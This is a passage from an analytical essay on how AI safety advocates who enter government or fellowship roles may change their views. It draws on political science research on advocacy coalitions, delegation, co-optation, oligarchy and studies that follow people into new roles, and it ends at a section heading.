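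The framework divides beliefs into three tiers. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as a view of what people owe to future generations. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one issue. Secondary beliefs are narrower and concern policy instruments and details. *Bargaining of Beliefs*, Greitens's 2007 doctoral dissertation on American pesticide regulation, gives the example of an environmental group whose policy core belief is that the government should regulate chemicals more strictly to protect health, and whose secondary belief is support for a particular bill on monitoring groundwater for one toxic chemical. For an AI safety advocate, the policy core might be that governments should restrict the most powerful systems to prevent a catastrophe, and a secondary belief might be that companies should report incidents within three days rather than thirty.

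Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith hypothesized that people give up secondary beliefs before they admit weaknesses in the policy core. People cannot weigh every new fact on its merits, so they filter and interpret new facts through what they already believe. A staffer who learns that no company can investigate an incident in three days can accept a thirty-day deadline and keep all her other opinions. Doubting the policy core would be much harder for her, because most of her other opinions on the issue, and her choice of allies, depend on it. Another of the framework's hypotheses is that the line-up of allies and opponents on a major controversy stays fairly stable for about a decade.

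This theory suggests that a fellow will leave the Senate with new opinions about deadlines, thresholds and the design of agencies, but on the same side as before. However, people may disagree about which tier a demand belongs to. A fellow who prefers a reporting rule to a moratorium may regard both as instruments, and so see the switch as a secondary change. A volunteer may regard the moratorium as the whole point of the movement, and think anyone who drops it has changed sides. The framework gives no rule for settling this in advance, so an analyst can describe the same fellow as a loyal member who learned something or as a defector.

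Dowding's critical review, *The advocacy coalition framework*, judges most of the framework's hypotheses relatively trivial and finds little empirical confirmation of them. Researchers have kept revising the framework, and Jenkins-Smith and Weible (2025), in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, collected eleven recent case studies from around the world together with proposals for adapting it. Ingold, Fischer and Varone (2025) write that it is largely unclear how people organize and agree when an issue is new, probably because their policy beliefs are not yet well established. If AI safety is still such an issue, some insiders who seem to be abandoning core beliefs may be forming them for the first time.

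The framework is more useful for predicting where learning happens. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected opposing coalitions to learn from each other mainly when conflict is moderate and they meet in a forum with professional norms and enough prestige that both sides attend. Legislative staff and agency experts spend much of their working lives in settings like that. Volunteers mostly talk to other volunteers, and Weible and Nohrstedt report evidence that learning within a coalition reinforces its members' existing beliefs. Together, these points suggest that the base may be growing more certain of its beliefs while insiders absorb some of the other side's arguments.

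The evidence on learning between coalitions is mixed. A study of Danish pharmacy policy, cited by Weible and Nohrstedt, found that such learning changed policy core beliefs as well as secondary ones, contrary to the hypothesis. If that is common, a sponsoring organization cannot assume that two years in a professional forum will change its members' views only about details.

The framework also includes the devil shift, Sabatier's term for the tendency of people in a political conflict to exaggerate how powerful and malicious their opponents are. An insider who negotiates with company lobbyists every week has more chances to correct that exaggeration than a volunteer who only reads about them. She may then sound naive to the base even if her estimate is more accurate. The lobbyists' pleasantness may also lead her to judge them too favorably.

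### Moderate agencies and constrained leaders

Two of the framework's hypotheses almost directly describe the gap between insiders and the movement's base. The first is that administrative agencies usually take more moderate positions than their interest-group allies. The second is that leaders of groups whose members join for a cause (purposive groups) are more constrained in the beliefs and positions they express than leaders of groups whose members join for economic benefits (material groups).

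An agency probably avoids extreme positions because it needs a budget from legislators of both parties and has to defend its rules in court. The head of a cause-based group probably has more trouble justifying a concession than the head of a trade association, who can show members that it saved them money. Members of a cause-based group joined because of the position its head would be conceding.

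If both hypotheses are right, people who agree in private can appear to disagree in public. For example, an agency official and the director of a campaign group might both privately rate a halt to AI development at 6 out of 10. If the official says 5 in meetings because the agency could not defend a higher rating, and the director says 8 because her donors expect it, their stated ratings differ by 3 points.

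Few studies have tested these hypotheses, and the results are uneven. Weible and Nohrstedt describe the evidence on the framework's coalition hypotheses as mixed. The studies they list include an analysis by Jenkins-Smith and colleagues of testimony at congressional hearings on offshore oil and gas. The listed studies found that some members stayed with their coalition for years and others defected. These findings are more relevant to whether members stay loyal than to whether they become more moderate.

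Moyson's conference paper *The Politics of Hydraulic Fracturing* offers a more direct test, using several hundred newspaper articles to compare the politics of fracking in several countries. Its results suggest that public agencies were less moderate than the framework would lead one to expect, and that they differed considerably from one another. Compromise was more likely where agencies were more moderate. Newspaper coverage may make agencies look more partisan than they are, because quiet compromise attracts little attention from reporters. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that government work in itself makes people moderate, and much may depend on which agency employs them.

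*Bargaining of Beliefs* points to a different explanation for moderation. Greitens coded advocacy groups' opening statements at congressional hearings on pesticides between 1982 and 2003. The stated beliefs of the consumer and environmental groups changed in bursts rather than drifting steadily toward the centre, and the groups took on beliefs favourable to agribusiness when a change in the law seemed imminent. He concludes that the groups were bargaining with their beliefs.

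These organizations were outside government, so employment in an agency cannot explain the change, but being close to a decision might. Insiders are close to decisions nearly all the time, whereas the base is close to one only when a bill is about to pass. If this causes the gap between them, the gap should narrow as a vote approaches and widen again afterwards. The dissertation also shows why testimony is a poor guide to conviction, since a group may change its stated beliefs in order to bargain without changing what it believes.

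*Emotion and the Advocacy Coalition Framework* adds that policymakers sometimes act as emotionally anchored members of a coalition and at other times promote its aims without that attachment. The article is conceptual and offers no measurements, but the distinction can help a movement understand its insiders, since one who no longer sounds angry may still be working for the same result.

### The ally principle and the insider with two principals

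Theories of coalitions treat insiders and campaigners as allies. In theories of delegation, a principal hands a task to an agent, who has some freedom in carrying it out. The agent usually knows more than the principal, which makes delegation both useful and risky. Under the ally principle, a principal should, other things being equal, give more freedom to an agent whose aims are closer to its own.

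A simple model shows when a senator should delegate to a staffer who knows more than she does but wants a different outcome. Suppose the outcome of a policy equals the policy chosen plus a shock, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The senator wants an outcome of 0, and her loss is the square of the outcome's distance from 0. Only the staffer can see the shock. If she decides alone, her best choice is a policy of 0, and her average loss is the average of the squared shock, 1/3. If she lets the staffer decide, he offsets the shock and delivers his own preferred outcome, *a*, so her loss is *a*². She should therefore delegate if *a*² is less than 1/3, which means that his preferred outcome is within about 0.58 of hers. She should tolerate more disagreement on subjects that are more uncertain.

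There is some evidence that legislators behave this way. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, in *Delegating Powers* (1999), found that the United States Congress gave executive agencies less discretion when the president belonged to a different party from the one that controlled Congress.

An insider is a harder case because both the employing office and the sponsoring organization may think of her as their agent. If the office's position is 0, the base's is 1, and each accepts only someone within 0.58 of its own position, a candidate acceptable to both must fall between 0.42 and 0.58. Every insider would then start work about halfway between the movement and the government, roughly half a point from the base, entirely because of selection. If the base hardened and moved to 1.2, nobody would be acceptable to both. The numbers are invented, but they suggest why a movement that grows more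 radical may find that nobody it trusts can get hired.

The two principals also have very different rights. The senator can instruct the staffer, read his drafts and dismiss him. The sponsoring organization may have paid for the fellowship, but a public official owes his duty to his employer and the public. If the organization made its money depend on how he drafted a bill, it would be doing what the Washington ethics watchdogs feared. The organization also cannot see most of his work. When a strong provision disappears from a bill, people outside cannot tell whether the insider fought for it and lost, traded it for something better, or never raised it. Delegation theorists usually assume that a principal can at least observe the result and reward or punish the agent for it. A sponsoring organization can do little of this, so its main influence is its choice of whom to support.

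Even there, the ally principle has exceptions. The economist Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that a society can do better by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does, because businesses and unions then believe that prices will stay under control. Similarly, a staffer known for caution may be more useful to a movement's base than one who agrees with it on everything, because colleagues will take him seriously when he says a danger is urgent.

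### An insider who weakens her own side

*Going Into Government* (Hübert, Rezaee and Colner, 2021) shows that an advocate who enters government can reduce her group's influence over policy even if she still shares its aims. In the paper's formal model, she leaves an interest group to work for a government that disagrees with it, and she may choose to go even when the move reduces the group's influence. Most worries about insiders instead concern agents who stop sharing the movement's aims.

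Hübert and colleagues had in mind people like Todd Park, the technology entrepreneur whom President Obama turned to when healthcare.gov crashed at its launch in October 2013. Watchdog groups had objected to the White House's hiring from the technology industry, but Hübert and colleagues suggest that such hiring can also make a government less dependent on the industry.

In the model, a policy has a position, on which the government and the group disagree, and a quality, which both want to be high. Producing quality takes resources. The government first decides whether to pay for the capacity to produce it. The group then decides whether to offer a finished policy, for example by drafting a bill or helping to write a regulation. Finally, the government accepts the offer or makes its own policy. The group has influence because a government that cannot produce quality will accept a position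 it dislikes to get a policy that works.

The insider starts as an employee of the group. If she moves to the government, quality becomes easier for the government to produce and may become harder for the group, which has lost a skilled worker. Hübert and colleagues deliberately choose assumptions that weaken the case for moving. She shares the group's preferred position exactly, cannot change what the government wants, and gains no money or career advantage. They also assume that employees carry out their employer's decisions faithfully, so the problem that the ally principle addresses does not arise.

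A simplified illustration of the model shows how the group loses ground. Let *x* be the policy's position and *q* its quality. The government prefers position 0 and receives *q* − *x*². The group prefers position 1, and producing quality lowers its payoff by 2*q*², so it receives *q* − 2*q*² − (1 − *x*)². The government rejects any offer worth less to it than its fallback, *F*, the payoff it could get by making the policy itself.

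The group has no reason to give the government more than *F*, so it offers a policy with *q* − *x*² = *F*, or *q* = *x*² + *F*. Substituting this into the group's payoff leaves only *x* to choose. The slope of the payoff is 2 − 8*xq*, and the group does best where the slope is zero, at *xq* = 1/4.

When the government has no expertise, its fallback, *F*, is 0. The group's best offer then has *q* = *x*² and *x*³ = 1/4, so *x* is about 0.63. If the expert joins the government, the government can produce quality itself at a cost of *q*². Working alone, it would choose position 0 and quality 0.5, which is worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so *F* rises to 0.25. The group's best offer is now a position of 0.5 with a quality of 0.5.

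| | Expert stays with the group | Expert joins the government |
|---|---|---|
| Government's fallback, *F* | 0 | 0.25 |
| Position of the policy, *x* | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Quality of the policy, *q* | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Government's payoff | 0 | 0.25 |
| Group's payoff | −0.06 | −0.25 |

The group still makes an offer, since staying out would leave it with −0.5. But the concession it wins shrinks from 0.63 to 0.50, and it has to supply a better policy to get it. The illustration leaves out the government's cost of building capacity and any rise in the group's own costs.

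Whether she wants to go is a separate question. Write *x*₀ and *q*₀ for the policy if she stays, *x*₁ and *q*₁ for the policy if she enters, and *x̂* for the position that she and the group prefer. Hübert and colleagues show that she prefers to enter when

*b*(*q*₁ − *q*₀) > *α*[(*x̂* − *x*₁)² − (*x̂* − *x*₀)²],

where *b* is the value she places on quality and *α* the weight she gives to position. The left side is what she gains from a better policy, and the right side is what she loses because it has moved away from her.

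In the illustration, quality rises by 0.103 and the loss on position is 0.113. An expert who weighs the two equally, as the group does, would not enter. She would enter if her weight on position were below about 0.91 of her weight on quality. She would also enter if she weighed them equally but her preferred position were 0.9 instead of the group's 1, because her loss would then be 0.087.

Hübert and colleagues find that insiders have more incentive to enter government when they are more moderate or care less about position. The model therefore predicts that the people most willing to leave a movement's organizations for government would be those who already stood a little closer to the government, or who cared more about whether a rule works than about how far it goes.

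In their main version, unlike in the illustration, the group's cost rises linearly with quality, so the group's best concession does not depend on *F*. A stronger fallback only forces the group to supply more quality, and the concession shrinks because the group's own costs have gone up. An insider who agrees with the group on everything can then gain by leaving if she helps the government a great deal and hurts the group only a little. Hübert and colleagues report qualitatively identical results when the group's costs rise at an increasing rate with quality.

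If building capacity takes so many resources that the government will not do it even with the advocate on its staff, her skills go unused, the group's offer gets no better and may get worse, and she has no reason to enter. If her skills are so rare that the group gives up trying to influence policy after she leaves, she will enter only if the government's own policy becomes good enough to make up for its position. Between these extremes, the government builds capacity, the group keeps making offers, and the two compete to produce the better policy.

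The weak-government case matters to anyone thinking of joining the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the administration has barred from publishing its assessments. In the model, an expert who joins helps only if her employer will pay for what she needs to be useful.

A group might try to keep her by paying her more. Hübert and colleagues find that this raises the group's costs in much the same way as losing her does, so the group moderates its demands in either case. They also find that an insider who has reason to enter government would usually prefer that it hire one of her better-qualified colleagues instead, because the colleague would improve policy more.

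How far the model fits AI safety depends on where a group's influence comes from. A policy research centre that drafts export rules for understaffed agencies resembles the group in the model, and might well lose influence when its best analyst joins the agency. A campaign group that gets its influence from public pressure does not depend on the government's ignorance, and would lose little. The model also leaves out the main worry of critics of donor-funded fellows, that insiders will change what the government wants. When Hübert and colleagues allow for this in an appendix, entry helps the group. They make no claim about how often insiders change the government's aims, so their model is compatible with Politico's reporting.

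Soon after she takes the job, policy moves from 0.63 to 0.50, and the group finds the government harder to bargain with. Members could easily take this as evidence that she has sold out, although her goals have not changed.

### Co-optation at the Tennessee Valley Authority

Much later writing on co-optation derives from *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress created the Authority in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and improve farming in a poor region of the South. Its leaders said they would work through local institutions instead of imposing plans from Washington. In practice they handed much of the farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, an organization dominated by better-off farmers.

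Selznick defined co-optation as an organization's absorbing of new elements into its leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability or existence. He distinguished formal co-optation, in which outsiders receive a visible role and some of the responsibility but little power, from informal co-optation, in which an organization quietly shares real power with people strong enough to harm it. He classed the farmers' committees that helped to run local programmes as formal co-optation, and the arrangement with the colleges and the Farm Bureau as informal.

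The Authority gained powerful defenders who helped protect its controversial electricity programme. In return, it took on their positions. It sided with them against other New Deal agencies that were trying to help poor tenant farmers and conserve soil, and retreated from its plans to keep land around the reservoirs in public ownership.

In Selznick's best-known case of co-optation, the Tennessee Valley Authority, the newcomers changed the institution because they had power of their own. People who accuse a movement's insiders of having been co-opted usually mean that the institution changed the insiders. A movement whose members enter an agency might therefore ask whether they will have the power to make decisions, or only a seat on an advisory board and a share of the blame. The Farm Bureau defended the Authority because it was getting what it wanted, and did not have to be persuaded of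 anything. A sponsoring organization could similarly tone down its criticism of an agency to protect the people it has placed there, even if those people have not changed their minds or asked it to.

The sociologist Alvin Gouldner made the most influential criticism in 1955. He charged Selznick with fatalism for studying how organizations defeat democratic purposes while paying little attention to the conditions under which those purposes survive. Selection may also explain part of what Selznick described as a response to threats. Harcourt Morgan, whom President Roosevelt appointed as one of the Authority's three founding directors, had been president of the University of Tennessee, itself an agricultural college, and favoured working through such colleges from the start.

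### Michels on party leaders

*Political Parties* (1911), by the German sociologist Robert Michels, concerns leaders who stay inside their own movement. Michels had been a member of the Social Democratic Party, then the largest socialist party in Europe and formally committed to both revolution and internal democracy. He argued that it could achieve neither, because it was a large organization. A mass party needs full-time officials, who control its newspapers and funds, learn how to run meetings, and soon know far more than the members who elect them. The members are busy and often grateful, so they re-elect the officials. Michels called this result the iron law of oligarchy.

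Michels also argued that party officials become cautious because their livelihoods depend on the party's survival. A worker who has spent ten years at a desk as an official cannot easily return to the factory, so he comes to see anything that could provoke the state into destroying the party, such as a mass strike, as reckless. Preserving the organization becomes an end in itself, though the members built it as a means. In August 1914, three years after Michels's book appeared, the German Social Democratic Party's members of parliament voted to fund the war that the party had campaigned to prevent, and many readers have taken this as confirmation of his argument.

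Michels would expect the staff of a sponsoring organization to drift from its members as readily as the advocates it places in government do, since the staff also have salaries, expertise and an institution to protect. That seems to contradict the hypothesis that leaders of cause-based groups are tightly constrained. Both can be true if the constraint applies mainly to what leaders say. The German party kept its revolutionary language for years while its leaders acted cautiously.

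The main objection to Michels is that his law has exceptions. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the International Typographical Union, the American printers' union, where two standing parties contested elections and sitting officers regularly lost. They attributed this partly to printers spending their free time together, which taught many of them politics outside the leadership's control. They also pointed out that officers earned little more than working printers, so losing an election meant returning to a job that was nearly as good. The three did not think that many unions met these conditions. But if their explanation is right, the pull toward caution depends on how much a leader stands to lose by returning to ordinary work, which a movement can partly control.

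## Studies that follow people into a new role

Michels thought party officials grew cautious because they could not easily go back to the factory. In the early 1950s the American social psychologist Seymour Lieberman followed people from the shop floor into positions of authority and back again. *The Effects of Changes in Roles on the Attitudes of Role Occupants* (1956) reports what the same people thought before they took the new job, while they held it and, for some, after they had lost it. Few researchers since have studied people at all three stages.

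### Foremen and union stewards

In the autumn of 1951, Lieberman surveyed more than 2,000 workers at a home appliance company in the American Midwest about the company, its managers and the union. Over the following months, the company promoted 23 of them to foreman, and workers elected another 35 as union stewards, who take up complaints with management. At the end of 1952, he surveyed both groups again and compared them with workers who had stayed in their old jobs and had resembled them in 1951, in background and in their answers. A difference that already existed in 1951 was therefore unlikely to explain what he found, at least on the things he had measured.

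The new foremen had become friendlier to management and more critical of the union than the comparison group was. The new stewards had moved toward the union, though not as far. Lieberman thought the foremen's attitudes changed more because of differences between the two jobs. A foreman had a full-time post and had to leave the union, whereas a steward spent a few hours a week on union business and otherwise did his old job.

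He offered two reasons why a role might change opinions. The new foreman starts to compare himself with other foremen instead of his old workmates. He also has to do things, such as enforcing production standards, that are easier to live with if he believes in them. Randomized experiments on self-persuasion, in which people argue for an assigned position, bear on this second reason.

Then a recession reduced the company's need for foremen. By 1954 it had sent eight of the 23 back to ordinary work, and 12 were still foremen. Fourteen of the 35 stewards had also gone back, because they had lost an election or chosen not to run, and six were still stewards. When Lieberman surveyed the men a third time, the former foremen had mostly returned to their 1951 views. Those who were still foremen had kept their new opinions or moved further in the same direction. Former stewards also tended to return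 to their earlier views, but less consistently, and their views had changed less to begin with.

The groups are so small that when one of the eight former foremen changes an answer, the group's figure moves by 12.5 percentage points. Apart from the change of role, demotion also gives a man a reason to think worse of the company's managers. And Lieberman had to link each person's answers across three surveys, so a new foreman may have been careful about what he put in writing.

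Still, the foremen lost most of their new opinions after demotion, which suggests that those opinions belonged largely to the position. If the opinions had come from learning how the company really worked, most of them should have lasted. A movement rarely sees such a reversal among its own insiders, because they seldom go back to where they started. A Senate fellow who leaves for a think tank keeps the same colleagues and much the same work, so she may keep the same outlook, whether or not she would still hold it if she went back to volunteering.

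### Two surveys of the European Commission

Most government jobs last longer than the foremen's jobs in Lieberman's study, and the best-studied case of long service is the European Commission, the European Union's executive. Its staff rules require officials to serve the Union's interest and take no instructions from any government. Hooghe reasoned that if any international body could win over its employees, the Commission could.

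Two surveys of the European Commission's most senior permanent officials, one around 1996 and one around 2002, measured support for supranationalism, the view that European institutions should have more authority than national governments. In the first, 105 of 204 officials replied, and in the second, 93 of 230. They rated two statements from 1 to 7: that the member states should be the central pillars of the Union (scored in reverse), and that the Commission should become the Union's government.

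Across thirteen policy areas, the Commission officials supported decisions at the European level 65% of the time on average, compared with 56% for national elites and 53% for the public. But time in the Commission explained little of the variation among the officials. Each extra year of service was associated with an increase of 0.014 points on the seven-point scale, too small to distinguish from zero. At that rate, Hooghe calculates, a neutral official would need 71 years to become a mild supporter.

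The experience and views they brought with them mattered far more. Officials from federal countries such as Germany and Belgium, who had grown up with divided authority, were more comfortable with a European layer of government than those from centralized countries. All else being equal, an official near the bottom of the range on this measure scored 3.8 and one near the top scored 5.7. Left-wing officials also tended to be more supportive, while those who had spent more years in a national civil service tended to be less so.

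Her published figures allow a rough comparison. Officials' years of service had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 10.4. Multiplying this by 0.014 gives a difference of 0.15 points between an official with typical service and one who had served a standard deviation longer. The same calculation for the federalism of an official's home country gives 0.58 points, roughly four times as much.

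This is selection in a broad sense, since the difference existed before entry, but little of it comes from the Commission choosing people who believed in European integration. When Hooghe asked officials why they had joined, only about a quarter mentioned the ideal of European integration, while 39% mentioned a career. Even Jacques Delors, who as Commission president looked for officials to advance his programme, did not appoint people whose views differed by a statistically significant amount.

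Career incentives were most visible in officials' support for the Commission's independence from national pressure. Officials in departments that relied more on benchmarking, peer pressure and other non-binding methods had a career reason to cooperate with interested parties in the member states. In 1996 they scored about 1.3 points lower on support for independence than officials elsewhere. Support was also lower among officials whose compatriots were well organized in Brussels and so better able to advance those officials' careers. By 2002 neither group scored lower than its colleagues. The Commission had by then renounced national quotas for top jobs, though Hooghe had also changed the wording of the questions.

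The idea of socialization fits one group much better. Among the 78 officials who had joined before they turned 30, support was 0.077 points higher for each year of service, a rate that would move a neutral official to mild support in about thirteen years. But the design is weakest for this group. Because they all joined young, those with long service also belong to an older generation. If that generation had a stronger enthusiasm for Europe, formed when the war was a recent memory, the same pattern would appear even if nobody had changed their mind.

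Hooghe surveyed Commission officials twice, six years apart, which might have settled the question if the same people had answered both times. But more than half of the officials she interviewed in 1996 had left the Commission by September 2001, and she pooled the two sets of answers instead of tracking individuals.

Murdoch and colleagues wanted to follow individuals, but the 2008 and 2014 surveys were anonymous, so they matched questionnaires by age, gender, nationality, education, department and year of entry. They found 165 people, about 9% of those who answered in 2008. Their measure used nearly the same two statements as Hooghe's, on a scale from 1 to 5.

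Most officials' views had barely changed, and Murdoch and colleagues call the overall tendency toward more pro-European views very weak. Their evidence for socialization comes from comparing officials within the sample. Between the two surveys, the Commission split or merged several departments, and staff had little say in it. Officials in departments it left alone became more pro-European by 0.161 points on average, while those in reorganized departments became less pro-European by 0.163. The gap of 0.324 is about a third of the standard deviation of individual changes, and chance alone would seldom produce one so large. Routine changes of leadership, which staff expected, had no clear effect.

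The researchers think that a stable workplace gradually draws people toward its values and that an unexpected upheaval interrupts the process. The effect of upheaval appeared mainly among women and among officials who had joined after age 30. Those who joined young seemed to have absorbed the Commission's outlook too deeply for a reorganization to disturb it, which agrees with Hooghe's finding about early joiners. But the sample included only about 40 women, perhaps ten of whom worked in reorganized departments, so the result for women needs repeating.

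The gap could instead reflect anger at the Commission's political leaders, who had imposed reorganizations that some staff regarded as hostile. One of the two survey statements was that those same leaders, the College of Commissioners, should become the government of Europe. An official who was angry about losing his department might well disagree without having changed his view of European integration. Murdoch and colleagues also point out that unhappy officials may have been more likely to fill in the second questionnaire, which would exaggerate the effect.

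### Why the two designs disagree

*Several Roads Lead to International Norms* and *Do International Institutions Matter?* give similar estimates of average change when converted to a common scale, though the first seems to say that the Commission hardly changes its officials and the second seems to say that it does change them. The table gives the change per year as a share of each scale's full range, taking 5.5 years as the interval between the later surveys. The average for all the tracked officials assumes that 26% of them worked in reorganized departments, the share reported for the matched sample.

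| Officials | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Senior officials, 1996 and 2002 | 0.23% |
| Senior officials who joined before 30 | 1.28% |
| All officials tracked from 2008 to 2014 | 0.35% |
| Tracked officials in stable departments | 0.73% |
| Tracked officials in reorganized departments | −0.74% |

The tracked officials drifted by an average of about 0.08 points over the whole period, with a standard error of about 0.07, so the true average could easily be zero. The studies give similar estimates of how far the typical official drifts, but differ on what else that small average might hide.

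Hooghe's method compares people with different lengths of service, so it can hide socialization as well as make it appear where there is none. If each generation of recruits is keener on Europe than the last, and each official also becomes keener with time, the two trends can cancel out, and a single survey will show no difference between new and long-serving officials.

Tracking individuals removes that problem by comparing each person with himself. But because *Do International Institutions Matter?* uses this design, it cannot estimate the effect of anything that stays constant in a person, such as nationality or upbringing. Its finding that views changed in some departments is therefore compatible with Hooghe's finding that most of the differences among officials had other sources.

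Neither study began when people entered their new roles. The officials whom Murdoch and colleagues tracked had joined in 1997 on average, eleven years before the first survey. If most socialization happens in the first year or two, as many psychologists believe, both studies began after it had happened. Hooghe looked for faster change among newcomers and found none, though she could only compare them with other people.

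### New police officers and caseworkers

For *Becoming Bureaucrats* (2014), the political scientist Zachary Oberfield used repeated questionnaires and interviews to follow new police officers and welfare caseworkers from their entry into the job through their first two years. He wanted to know how recruits come to think about matters such as when to follow the rules strictly and when to use their own judgment.

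He found that the agencies had a limited influence on their recruits. People's views on arrival were still a good guide to their views two years later. A recruit who came in thinking that rules exist to be followed was likely to think so after hundreds of encounters with the public, though some of the reasoning had changed. This contradicts the popular view that the academy or the welfare office makes recruits think alike.

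Oberfield's study followed recruits for two years, about the length of a policy fellowship, so of these studies it comes closest in timing to the situation of many AI safety insiders. The jobs are less comparable, because police officers and caseworkers apply policy to individual people and their departments do not ask them to give up a cause. Oberfield could also follow only the recruits who stayed, and those who left because they found the job intolerable may have been under the most pressure to change.

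### State agency leaders under a new governor

Unlike foremen and police recruits, who change jobs, heads of government agencies sometimes keep the same job under a new boss, whom voters chose for reasons unrelated to the agency head. Geys, Lægreid and colleagues used these changes of boss in *I'm a Survivor* (2024) to test whether officials' party loyalties follow the party in power.

Geys and colleagues used surveys of the leaders of American state agencies, which researchers ran ten times between 1964 and 2008. Respondents were promised confidentiality and the questionnaires carried no names, so they matched questionnaires from successive rounds by sex, race, state of birth, state of employment, education, and the education and occupations of both parents. They also checked that age and years of service had risen by the right amount. In simulations, fewer than 1% of matches were false.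 This gave them 951 people who had answered at least twice, out of 10,399 who had answered.

The survey asked agency heads whether they considered themselves Democrats, Republicans or independents. From one round to the next, usually four years later, 83.6% gave the same answer, 14.5% went from a party to independent or the reverse, and only 1.9% switched parties. They change their party identification about as often as ordinary American voters do.

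Geys and colleagues then estimated how these movements depended on the governor. The table shows the probability that a leader who remained in office moved left (toward the Democrats) or right (toward the Republicans).

| Governor's party | Leader moves left | Leader moves right |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.7% | 7.5% |
| Moves left | 9.8% | 4.6% |
| Moves right | 4.5% | 12.0% |

The pattern is much the same in both directions. Of every 100 leaders who stayed on under a governor further to the right, 12 moved right and between four and five moved left, a net shift of about 7.5. When the governor's party did not change, the net shift was under one. The new governor therefore accounts for a net shift of roughly seven leaders in a hundred, most of whom only gave up a party label or took one on. The evidence is firmer for moves to the right (p = 0.01) than for moves to the left, where the result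 is not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.08).

Several checks suggest that the governor was the cause. Neither a change in the president's party nor a swing in the state's presidential vote had a comparable effect, so leaders were probably not just following the public mood. Their reported salaries and working hours did not change when the governor's party did. Among the 138 people who had answered three or more times, a future change of governor did not predict a present change in a leader's own party, as it would have if leaders had already been switching.

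The effect was stronger among leaders whose appointment needed the governor's consent and among those who dealt with the governor or the governor's staff at least once a month. It was also strongest in states where a person's party can be identified from their participation in elections, and where the parties stood further apart. Geys and colleagues found no shift among the 132 people who got their jobs by other routes, mostly under civil service rules.

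These findings are consistent with leaders protecting their jobs, but also with ordinary persuasion, since leaders who depend on the governor also have closer contact with the governor. Geys and colleagues suggest a third explanation, the discomfort of disagreeing every day with one's boss, and do not claim to separate the three. Career incentives cannot explain every change of this kind, since some American judges have shifted ideologically even though nobody could remove them for their opinions.

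The promise of confidentiality makes outright lying less likely, and fewer than 2% of the matched leaders declined to name a party. There is slight evidence of concealment. Among leaders who had shared the old governor's party and then got a governor from the other party, 2.78% stopped answering the party question, compared with 0.56% of those whose governor's party still matched their own, but the differences among the groups in this test were not statistically significant.

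The 951 are by definition people who stayed in office. Geys and colleagues report that about 58% of all the leaders surveyed had been in office through at least one change in the governor's party. This is not a survival rate, because the surveys missed leaders whom a new governor had already removed. The share was 65% among leaders who had not needed the governor's consent and 50% among those who had. If inflexible leaders were the most likely to leave, a survey of everyone in office when a new governor arrived would have found a smaller shift. Geys and colleagues tested how much this could reduce the effect by adding imaginary leavers who never changed their party. The effect shrank but remained, even when these leavers made up 40% of the total.

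### Officials who neither leave nor convert

Spenkuch, Teso and Xu matched federal personnel files to voter registration records, which makes it possible to follow career officials who keep both their jobs and their politics. They found partisan cycles in turnover among appointees but none in the civil service. Since career officials do not leave when the White House changes hands, a large share of them are always working for a president of the other party.

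Spenkuch, Teso and Xu compared how the same officials managed government contracts under presidents of both parties. When the president was from the opposing party, cost overruns were about 8% higher than the average overrun. They attribute this to morale, saying that people put less effort into a mission they do not share.

Their results are more consistent with those of *I'm a Survivor* than they first appear. People leave or shift a little toward the politician when a politician controls their job, but mostly keep their views, and may lose some of their drive, when rules protect it. An AI safety specialist in a protected technical post under an unsympathetic administration may therefore remain as worried as ever but get less done. Views shift most in positions like that of a legislative aide, whom one politician hires, sees every day and can dismiss at will.

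### How large is socialization beside selection?

In the studies that allow a comparison, the differences people bring to a role look larger than the changes that follow. Among senior Commission officials, national background mattered about four times as much as time served. The recruits Oberfield studied mostly kept their initial outlook. The average Commission official tracked over more than five years changed little, and five in six state agency leaders kept the same party label.

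Lieberman's foremen are the exception, and they changed more probably because their role did. They moved from one side of a dispute to the other, with new duties, new colleagues and the employer's interests to defend, and the questionnaire asked about that dispute. An activist who joins a sympathetic senator's staff changes much less. If she joins an agency that her movement is campaigning against, her position is closer to the foremen's and her views will probably shift more, though much of that shift may reverse if she leaves.

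Small effects are also hard to detect. If AI safety fellows changed as fast as Hooghe's early joiners, the fastest-changing group of Commission officials, they would move 0.15 points on her seven-point scale in two years, equivalent to 0.26 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A comparison of 35 fellows with 35 unsuccessful finalists has a margin of error of about 0.94 points on the latter scale, and reducing it to 0.26 would take about thirteen cohorts. If a survey of one or two cohorts found no change, it could rule out a change as large as the foremen's but not one this small.

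Averages can also hide movement in opposite directions. Commission officials in stable departments and those in reorganized ones moved by almost exactly the same amount, one group up and the other down. An organization that averaged all its insiders might find no drift even if some had come to trust their agency and others to despise it.

### Party labels and strategic views

The largest of these studies, *I'm a Survivor*, measured party identity, which is different from a view on strategy. Two officials who call themselves Democrats can disagree about whether to seek a moratorium or a reporting rule, and an official can stop calling himself a Republican without changing his mind about either. Party identity is even less informative about views on AI, because members of both American parties have sponsored AI rules and members of both have opposed them.

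How much people's party loyalty shifts in a new role cannot serve as an estimate of how much their policy opinions shift. People usually acquire a party early and keep it, so an opinion about the right deadline for incident reports is probably easier to change. The theory of advocacy coalitions also predicts that secondary beliefs change first. But the pressure to change party is stronger too, because a governor cares about the party of an agency head and may have no opinion on her deadlines.

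Some of the change may have been in the party label alone. From 1994 the state surveys also asked leaders to place themselves on a seven-point scale from conservative to liberal. These answers also moved in the governor's direction, but more weakly, perhaps only because the sample was smaller. Another possible reason is that leaders find it easier to call themselves independents under a new governor than to change their political views. Geys and colleagues had no data on what the leaders did in office, so they could not tell whether a leader who had dropped a party label ran her agency any differently.

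In party identity, leaders moved toward the governor's party, whether it was left or right, and not toward the centre. An insider working for a politician more radical than she is could therefore be pulled toward bolder demands, although movements usually expect government to make their people more moderate. Her movement's base would be unlikely to complain about that kind of drift.

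## Experiments on arguing for a position and answering to an audience

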